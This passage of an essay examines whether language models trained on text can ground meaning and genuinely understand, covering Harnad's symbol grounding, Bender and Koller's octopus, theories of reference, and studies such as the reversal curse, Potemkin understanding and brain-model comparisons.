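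## Can text alone give a model's words meaning?

A network could have an elaborate internal structure with no connection to the world. Gurnee and Tegmark could read a city's latitude from Llama 2's activations, but only after training a probe on real coordinates. Critics have long argued that a system trained only on text learns how words go together but not what they refer to. If they are right, the fourth premise of the argument from prediction fails, because an internal model that isn't about anything can't amount to understanding. Researchers use "grounding" to mean whatever connects a word or representation to the thing it is about.

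### A dictionary in an unknown language

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the problem in 1990. Imagine trying to learn Chinese, with no other language to start from, out of a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition consists of more unknown symbols, and looking those up only leads to others. Harnad drew a conclusion about the AI programs of the time, which followed written rules for handling symbols:

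1. Such a program handles symbols only by their shapes.
2. A definition made of further symbols connects one shape to other shapes, and to nothing outside them.
3. If all its symbols get their meaning this way, none of them means anything to the program itself. They have meaning only for the people who read them, like the words in a book, a comparison that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) also uses.
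4. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning in another way.

Harnad thought the senses could provide this starting set. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes, he proposed that people form sensory images of things and then pick out the features that distinguish one category from another. These representations give meaning to a basic set of words, which can be combined to define the rest. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by seeing them can learn "zebra" from a description and recognize the first zebra they see.

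In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues traced which words define which others, and found that about 1% of a dictionary's words were enough to define all the rest. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes direct grounding through the senses and movement from indirect grounding through words. His argument is therefore compatible with learning almost an entire vocabulary from text, but a model trained only on text has no direct grounding even for that 1%.

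Harnad hoped that neural networks would connect a program's symbols to sensory input. A language model is a neural network, but its input is text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve the problem, since a vector can be just as disconnected from the world.

### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this kind of objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. A language model's training data contains only the expressions. They argue that a model can't learn meaning from this data because expressions alone don't indicate what speakers intend to communicate by them.

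To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk well. When the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can praise the idea without being found out, because the other islander often replied that way. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has no useful answer.

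Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and its replies were useless. Newer models give sensible advice about bears, but unlike the octopus, which has heard only two people chatting, they have read a great deal by people who have met bears or learned about them from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the octopus always answers well and the islanders may never notice. Many people would still feel that its messages mean nothing to it. But this version of the argument predicts no observable failure, so its only support is that feeling.

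The claim that expressions don't indicate what they are about is also open to doubt. Bender and Koller grant that a model trained on text paired with some record of what it is about could learn meaning to the extent that the record shows it. Jin and Rinard's Karel programs, for example, came with grids showing the world before and after each program ran. Ordinary text has partial equivalents, such as code followed by its output, or a recipe followed by complaints that the cake sank. Like the grids, these reach the model only as tokens.

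Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the objection its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper concerns the cost of large models, the biases in their training data, and readers who see meaning in fluent text where there is none. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how they are likely to combine, without any reference to meaning.

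This description makes one claim about how models work and another about meaning. The experiments with impossible Othello boards and with Claude's step from Dallas to Texas count against the claim about how models work, at least as a general description. That claim also doesn't follow from the fact that models predict tokens, because that fact doesn't show which mechanism produces the predictions. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the re-description fallacy. The experiments don't settle the claim about meaning, since a network could use an internal structure that refers to nothing.

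### Comprehension and experience

On 29 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV posted a passage from his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Zeale's *Pope Leo's social media post about AI goes viral* (2026), he wrote that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and don't know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He added that they may imitate, "but they do not understand what they produce".

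The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the post a few days later in response to a new interview with Hinton. He summarizes its point as being that true comprehension comes from experience, not from approximating text. Marcus argues that a language model in effect memorizes the internet, whereas a person builds a mental model from experience of the world. He also warns against concluding from similar outputs that people and models produce them in similar ways.

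That warning is sound, but his description of models is too simple, because they contain mechanisms that memorization doesn't explain. The Pope's point doesn't depend on that description. His examples are things people know by living through them, as in Turner's story of the mother and daughter. But the daughter can still talk about love and be wrong about it, so a word can still refer to something its speaker hasn't experienced.

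### Can meaning come from relations among concepts?

Researchers in natural language processing are divided over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half agreed that it could.

One way to defend the view that text alone can give words meaning is to deny that meaning depends on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning arises from conceptual role, which consists of a concept's relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, yet people use these words meaningfully because they know how they connect to others. Two phrases can also refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people had to discover that they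 were the same object. Text contains a great deal of information about relations between concepts. Piantadosi and Hill add that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has learned these relations, because knowing its design, training data or objective isn't enough.

Relations between words do seem to be enough to determine what some words mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this may be true of "and" and "or". It is harder to explain the meaning of "coconut" this way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Both words had much the same role in his thinking, as names for some kind of deciduous tree. But he still meant elms when he said "elm", so something besides the word's role had to determine its meaning.

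Othello provides an exact example of the problem. Suppose we swap every tile with its mirror image across one of the board's diagonals, so that C5 becomes E3. Every legal game turns into another legal game, and random play produces the two equally often. Transcripts of random games therefore can't establish whether the token "C5" stands for the tile people call C5 or for E3, even if a network learns every relation between the tiles.

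The world is much less symmetrical than an Othello board, so a large enough network of concepts might fit it in only one way. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, including ones that describe no real world. If a person or a model has a network that fits the real world, something beyond the relations between its concepts must explain why.

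### Reference at second hand

Putnam's own explanation was that other people in his community could identify elms. Saul Kripke made a related point about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people know of Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. Their belief is wrong, but it is still about Peano, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model's words may refer to things in much the same way, since the model learned them from text written by such a community.

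This is a good answer to anyone who thinks speakers must have had contact with a thing to refer to it. It is less clear that a model counts as part of the chain. Kripke required people who learn a name to intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from, and whether language models have intentions is disputed. Ants that happened to trace "Peano" in the sand wouldn't be referring to anyone. A model's use of the name isn't accidental in that way, because it depends on what people wrote about Peano. The model's case is somewhere between that of the ants and that of a student who has only read about him.

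### Reference through causes and functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain reference without relying on a model's intentions. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and move |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
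| Communicative | What both people in a conversation take the word to mean |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly to the world. Other kinds of grounding connect it to more representations, which doesn't explain how any of them came to represent things in the world, such as dogs.

That includes sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's solution. To show why, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect "dog" with barking and fur in great detail. But it would still learn from records of other beings' contact with the world, as a language model does. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference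 of degree.

They explain referential grounding with the kind of philosophical theory discussed earlier in connection with Othello-GPT's board. To refer to a thing, an internal state must carry information about it, as smoke does about fire, and evolution or learning must have favoured that state because carrying this information helped the system succeed. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke has no function, but these cells have the function of detecting edges, and they fail at it when they fire with no edge present.

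Language models plausibly meet the first condition, because the world shapes what people write. People who describe dogs have usually met some, and even word order can follow events, as in Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici". Sentence probabilities also depend on what writers believe, as the work on entailment found. A model's connection to the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others.

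The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on post-training, in which developers reward factual accuracy. Internal states that help the model give true answers then persist because of the information they carry about the world. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in some formal domains, such as board games. Their case for reference in chatbots thus fits poorly with Sutskever's view that understanding comes from pretraining.

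Their reliance on post-training also has a weakness, because people who rate a model's answers reward the ones they believe, so a convincing false answer is rewarded as much as a true one. Training may then favour states that carry information about what raters accept rather than what is true. Training on problems whose answers software can check avoids this, but most such problems come from mathematics and programming.

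Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant here, but considers the problem unsolved. Two readers of the blog post had a simpler objection. One pointed out that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature without any understanding. The other pointed out that engineers tune even simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. By this standard, a thermostat might refer to temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, because they claim only that a model's internal states can be about things, which they say doesn't require understanding or a mind. If their argument works, it removes one objection to Hinton and Sutskever but doesn't show that models understand.

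### Colours without sight

If text carries traces of the world, a model should be able to recover some of the world's structure from it. Colour is a good test because a text-only model gets no visual input. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), compared such models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The two corresponded better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool. This fits Sutskever's remark about red, orange and blue.

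Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 some colour words with their RGB codes, the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour words. It may have memorized some of these codes, since many web pages list them. In a related test, GPT-3 applied words like "left" and "north" to a small grid made of text characters. It could still do this after the researchers rotated the grid, which would have made memorized positions wrong.

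### Do language and vision models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a broader comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), using about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was greater for language models that predicted text better. The paper's explanation, which is close to Sutskever's, is that pictures and text are both projections of the same world, so networks that learn either well should come to represent that world in similar ways.

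The best language models scored about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means all ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is real, but most neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

Later checks weakened the result. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that some similarity scores rise just because networks are larger. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairs, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, though vision and language models still agreed to some extent about which items were close neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, reports that agreement falls substantially when the comparison includes millions of items, and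 that the remaining agreement reflects broad categories more than fine detail. Some drop is expected, because a terrier's nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures may be the other dogs, while among millions they have to be terriers in similar poses. But Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models didn't continue the upward trend, which is stronger evidence against the idea that better prediction steadily brings the two kinds of model together.

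Another experiment bears more directly on Harnad's dictionary. In *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tried to pair categories of pictures with words without using any captioned pictures. They compared only the distances among the pictures with the distances among the words. Ten categories and ten words can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and for many small sets like this the distances were enough to find largely correct pairings. The researchers looked for sets on which the method was likely to work, so the result may not extend to a whole vocabulary. But it shows that relations among words can sometimes reveal what the words refer to, once there is something to match them with.

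### Models that see and act

Leading models now train on images as well as text, and many of them act through software tools. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to these models as it stands, because their training data no longer consists only of expressions. They also have some of the sensory connections that Harnad asked for. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active for both descriptions and pictures of the bridge. But Harnad's standard also requires a machine's words to be connected to what it can do with things, as a robot's could be.

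Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model that receives images may learn only patterns among pixels, and a language model that sends instructions to a robot's separate control system doesn't gain reference just because the robot moves. They see more promise in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and movements together. Some internal states in these models persist because they help the system choose actions that have the right results. A coding agent rewarded when its program passes the tests is in a similar position, at least with respect to the program, because the reward depends on what the program does rather than on whether a rater likes the answer.

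If a model's words refer to things because it has processed pictures or acted on objects, that doesn't show that predicting text is enough. Giving a model a camera also doesn't address the Pope's point, which was about knowing friendship from within.

Even if a model's internal states are about the world, they may not be about the things that people have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model trained on human writing could still learn to divide up the world in whatever way helps it predict text or earn rewards. A feature that researchers label "dog" might then stand for a category that includes most dogs but leaves out a few breeds, and that matches no human concept.

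## How does what models have differ from human understanding?

Hinton thinks people understand language in much the same way as language models do. If he is right, models should mostly make the same kinds of mistakes as people. They do share some human mistakes, but researchers have also found failures that look very odd in a system that otherwise writes and answers like a person.

### Facts that work in one direction

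A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models often can't. They made up facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 wordings of each fact, all with the description before the name. The largest GPT-3 model then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name.

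For other facts, the training sentences put the name first. The model was right 50% of the time when the prompt also put the name first, but never when it had to supply the name. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better, and training them on other facts in both orders didn't help.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is the cause. When a network trains on "A is B", the loss comes from predicting B after A, so training changes what the network computes when given A. That step doesn't reward it for producing A when given B. The model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic.

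The team also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the test with made-up facts, because far more text starts with Tom Cruise than with his mother, and many of his fans might not recognize her name either.

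Newer models do much better on real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked about the fact in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when it reversed that order. When GPT-5 could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Since many of these facts probably appear online in both orders, the result doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact that appeared in its training data in only one order.

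Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and just have trouble recalling it in one. But a list that includes Oasis gives the model the name, so the model can check the fact in the direction it learned.

Learning from text doesn't have to produce this failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a way to make next-token models reverse facts by changing only the training data. However, a model that can answer in both directions may store each direction separately instead of keeping a single record of the fact. *The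 Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports evidence of this in networks whose training had fixed the problem.

Order also affects human recall. For example, the alphabet is harder to say backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found, in which training a model on 30 wordings of a fact in one direction had no detectable effect on its recall of that fact in the other.

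### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A system trained to predict internet text might do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where this shouldn't matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One was decoding a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

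The effect is what one would expect from a system that decodes imperfectly and fills the gaps with what it knows about English. For such a system,

P(answer | message) ∝ P(answer) × P(message | answer).

If the system decoded perfectly, the last term would be zero for every sentence except the right one, and it wouldn't matter how common that sentence was. But suppose some letters are uncertain, so that the right sentence fits the message nine times better than a wrong one, while the wrong one is 100 times more common in English. The right sentence gets a probability of only 9/(9 + 100), or about 8%.

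How common a task is also matters. People online often encode text by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, but they hardly ever shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it was 12. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31.

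Training models to reason in writing reduced these effects. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. On most tasks, o1 did almost equally well on the common and rare versions, though differences reappeared when the tasks were harder. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning before giving unlikely answers.

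The evidence from 2026 is less direct. GPT-4 sometimes miscounted letters, such as by answering 30, a common number, when the correct count was 29. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. The test had only five items and didn't vary how common the right number was, so newer models could still favor common numbers on harder tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that explicit instructions for decoding the cipher helped most with the uncommon shifts, but it mainly tested older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

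People also let what is likely influence tasks where it shouldn't matter. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they believe the conclusion, although it doesn't follow. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models also reason better about believable content, in patterns much like people's. Still, someone decoding a cipher by hand usually gets a few letters wrong and wouldn't produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as a model can.

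### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

If a student can say that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, a teacher can reasonably assume that the student will recognize one, without asking about every possible haiku. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this inference depends on how people misunderstand things. A student who thinks the pattern is five, eight and five will get both the definition and the examples wrong in the same way.

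They express this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example or statement as right or wrong, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a good test for people if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A person who answers every question in S correctly understands the concept. This is guaranteed only for interpretations in F, so a model that can misunderstand the concept in a way no person does may pass the test without understanding it. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

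"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when asked whether something was an example, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

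In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, recognized that it didn't. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When the researchers showed it this answer in a new conversation, the model didn't accept it.

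To measure such inconsistency, the team had models produce examples and non-examples of concepts and later judge their own answers. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its original answers about 32% of the time. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason in writing, this happened 2% of the time or less. But despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed more of the editing tasks than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.

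These failures are real, but the claim that people don't fail this way rests on selected examples rather than a test of people. People can know a principle and still misapply it. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked university students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube. Many, including some who had taken physics, drew a path that kept curving. Some of the concepts in the Potemkin study, such as the sunk cost fallacy, are also easier to define than to recognize in a Reddit post. The rhyme example is more convincing, because nearly everyone who can explain the rhyme scheme can find a word that rhymes.

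All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) provides the closest evidence about newer ones. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could spot definitions with an essential part removed. One definition left out that a standby component takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 mentioned the main component's failure in its reasoning, as if the definition had included it, and then accepted the definition as correct. This is closer to a careless reader's mistake than to Potemkin understanding, because GPT-5.2 used the correct concept but missed the omission.

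Newer models still fail some questions that depend on noticing the obvious. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a category about unstated physical constraints. A typical question might be whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The roughly eight models tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, averaged 40% in this category, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%.

### "People confabulate too"

When people take a model's errors as proof that it doesn't understand, Hinton usually replies that humans make similar errors. He repeated this argument in October 2026 in a discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, Hinton said that a model's hallucinations, its confident false statements, don't show a lack of understanding, because people also reconstruct their memories and confabulate about things they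 believe they know. Pinker agreed that people had underestimated language models but stressed that models are useful only if their answers are right and people can check them.

In earlier talks Hinton used the example of John Dean, an adviser to Richard Nixon who testified about White House meetings before the public knew that Nixon had taped them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes. Dean had got many details wrong, including who had said what, but he was right about the cover-up and clearly understood what had been going on.

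This is a good reply about invented facts and quotations. It also applies to the model that misdescribed how it added two numbers, since people also give false accounts of their own thinking. Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model has stored but can recall only after some reasoning to a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Confabulation explains the other failures less well. People confabulate to fill gaps in memory, but GPT-4o had no gap to fill when it chose a word that didn't rhyme, because it had just explained the rule and the poem was in its context window. Confabulation also doesn't explain why GPT-3 learned a fact thoroughly in one direction and not at all in the other. Even where the parallel holds, it shows only that a system can make the error and still understand. Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, so a shared mistake is weak evidence that they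 understand in the same way.

### How much a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than models are trained on. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small corpora, estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, very roughly 11 trillion words, which is at least 130,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

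This comparison is partly misleading, because the corpus covers law, chemistry and dozens of languages that no twelve-year-old knows. Learning grammar takes much less text. Entrants in the BabyLM competition could train their networks on at most 100 million words, and in 2023 the best networks scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those networks learned by filling in hidden words, not by predicting the next one. Their results show that a network can learn a good deal of English from about as many words as a child hears, but not that it can learn what a child knows about the world.

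A child also learns from seeing, touching and moving, so words are only part of the data. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of its writer, who needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a driving licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads. Learner drivers have already spent some sixteen years watching things move, and a driverless taxi has to be much safer than someone who has just passed the test, but the gap is still huge. Waymo's system isn't a language model and learns from driving, so learning from text can't be the only reason models need so much data. The gap fits Sutskever's more recent view that models generalize much worse than people.

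Hinton accepts that people and networks learn under very different conditions. In lectures since 2023 he has pointed out that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and a person lives for about two billion seconds, which works out to 50,000 connections for every second of experience. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, was trained on about 37 tokens for every weight. Hinton suggests that gradient descent may be better than the brain's learning method at packing a great deal of knowledge into few connections. We may respect networks more for that, but it is also a reason to doubt that they learn as people do.

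### Learning from what one does

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the more important difference is that people learn by acting. "We always act and we learn," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it can't learn anything lasting from how its answers turn out. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. The training text contains no record of what the model's own advice led to. Sutton still thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to the summary of the 2026 interview.

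Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start AMI Labs, also wants systems that learn what their actions cause. He proposes a network that predicts a compressed description of what it can't see, such as a hidden part of a video or the next moment, instead of every pixel or word, so it can ignore details that don't matter. A second system would act, learn from the results and use the first to try out actions before choosing one. Transformer describes a robot that used an early version of this design, Meta's V-JEPA 2, to move objects it hadn't seen in training.

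This part of LeCun's case is less opposed to Sutskever's than it sounds, because LeCun objects mainly to predicting text and pixels, not to learning by prediction. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly by predicting hidden parts of clips from over a million hours of video, without taking any actions. It then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to predict the results of a robot's movements. If that worked, a network can learn a great deal about the world by watching, and a little experience of acting can make that knowledge useful.

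Sutton's objection is stronger because it applies to any system that learns only by observing. A model can learn from text that dropped glasses break, but it can't learn how its own answers will affect the person who asked for them unless someone trains it on that. Developers now do this in part, for example by rewarding a model for writing programs that pass tests. The objection therefore applies less to the models of 2026, but the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which Sutton recommends, and not from predicting text.

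### Comparing networks with brains

If people and models understand language in much the same way, their internal activity should have something in common. To test this, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to sentences, and run the same sentences through a language model. They then fit a linear map from the model's activations to the recordings and check how well it predicts the brain's response to new sentences. Researchers used the same method to look for an Othello board in a network, but here the map predicts brain activity.

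In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of human brain activity. In two of the datasets, the best model, a version of GPT-2, predicted nearly all the variation that any model could, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. The following year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported that people listening to a podcast showed brain activity related to the next word before they heard it, which suggests that the brain predicts words too.

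Later work gives several reasons to be careful with these results:

- **Simple features may explain much of the fit.** Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed Schrimpf's datasets in 2024. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other, so a random split can put near-duplicates in both the fitting and the test data. With such a split, a simple feature that only encoded closeness in time beat the language models.
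- **The fit depends more on the words than on how they combine.** Carina Kauf and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a sentence before giving it to the model hardly reduced the fit. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words and mean different things.
- **Other kinds of training work too.** Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth showed that networks trained to translate also predict brain activity well, so a good fit doesn't show that the brain learns by predicting the next word.

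The fit is real, however. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues reported that they had used GPT-2 to pick new sentences that strongly excited or quietened the brain's language areas, even in people whose data hadn't been used to fit the map. So the network and the brain share some information about sentences. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training and found that their fit to these areas improved mainly as they learned grammar, and was less closely related to their knowledge of the world and their reasoning. The evidence for similarity is therefore strongest for grammar, which has less to do with understanding a detective novel than world knowledge and reasoning do.

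### Hinton and Chomsky

At Starmus, Hinton also criticized linguists who denied that language models could understand language even as the models' abilities became clear. He said Noam Chomsky hadn't revised his position enough in light of the evidence. Chomsky has long argued that children can learn language from so little input only because the human mind is innately prepared for it.

Johan Bolhuis, Andrea Moro and two other researchers defend a position close to Chomsky's in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025). They hold that human language comes from a system in the mind that builds nested structures, while language models work out probabilities for strings of words. In "the dog that chased the cats is tired", for example, "is" agrees with "dog" because of the sentence's structure, although "cats" is closer. They conclude that models are useless for linguistics.

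A network that works with strings can still represent structure, as Othello-GPT represented a board. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found that they could largely reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from a language model's activations, although they didn't test whether the model used it. Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the 20 watts a brain needs with the 70 megawatts of a data centre that runs 100,000 processors. The difference shows how inefficient the machines are, but it isn't evidence about whether they understand.

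Their better argument concerns languages that humans could not naturally speak, such as one where a word's position in the sentence determines the grammar. Experiments suggest that the brain handles such rules differently from those of real languages. If networks learn these impossible languages as easily as real ones, they don't share whatever makes children good at learning real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 learned English more easily than several altered versions of it. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the largest difference was for randomly shuffled sentences, which aren't a language. They also cite two studies in which networks learned backwards English about as well as ordinary English.

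Hinton and his critics are partly addressing different questions. Models' ability to write good English is strong evidence against the claim that no machine could learn to do so from text, but it doesn't show how children learn from a tiny fraction as much language. Children might well need inborn help with grammar and still come to understand sentences through something like Hinton's adjustable word shapes. Bolhuis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that networks and children learn alike, but much less evidence about what a trained network and an adult have in common.

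### The same picture from a different network

Two systems can produce the same output but work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, shows this with small networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its brightness. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked and the software bred variations of them. The researchers trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

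The difference appeared when the researchers changed the networks' weights one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually bent or smeared the whole picture. This network had learned to produce the skull without learning anything that corresponded to a mouth or to the face's symmetry.

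The researchers call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge as several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that gradient descent tends to produce such representations and that larger networks may not fix this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can agree on all the usual data yet behave differently when someone intervenes on them, so test scores can't reveal the problem.

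For large language models this is only a hypothesis, since the experiments used tiny networks that each drew one picture. Coda-Forno and colleagues found separate entries for the two directions of a fact, as the hypothesis would predict. But two other results show the opposite of a fractured representation. The network trained on two versions of Othello mostly used one representation of the board for both, and when Anthropic's researchers swapped "France" for "China" inside Claude, the model's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed together. Large models probably contain both kinds of knowledge, which would help explain why they can do so well on one question and so badly on another that seems no harder.

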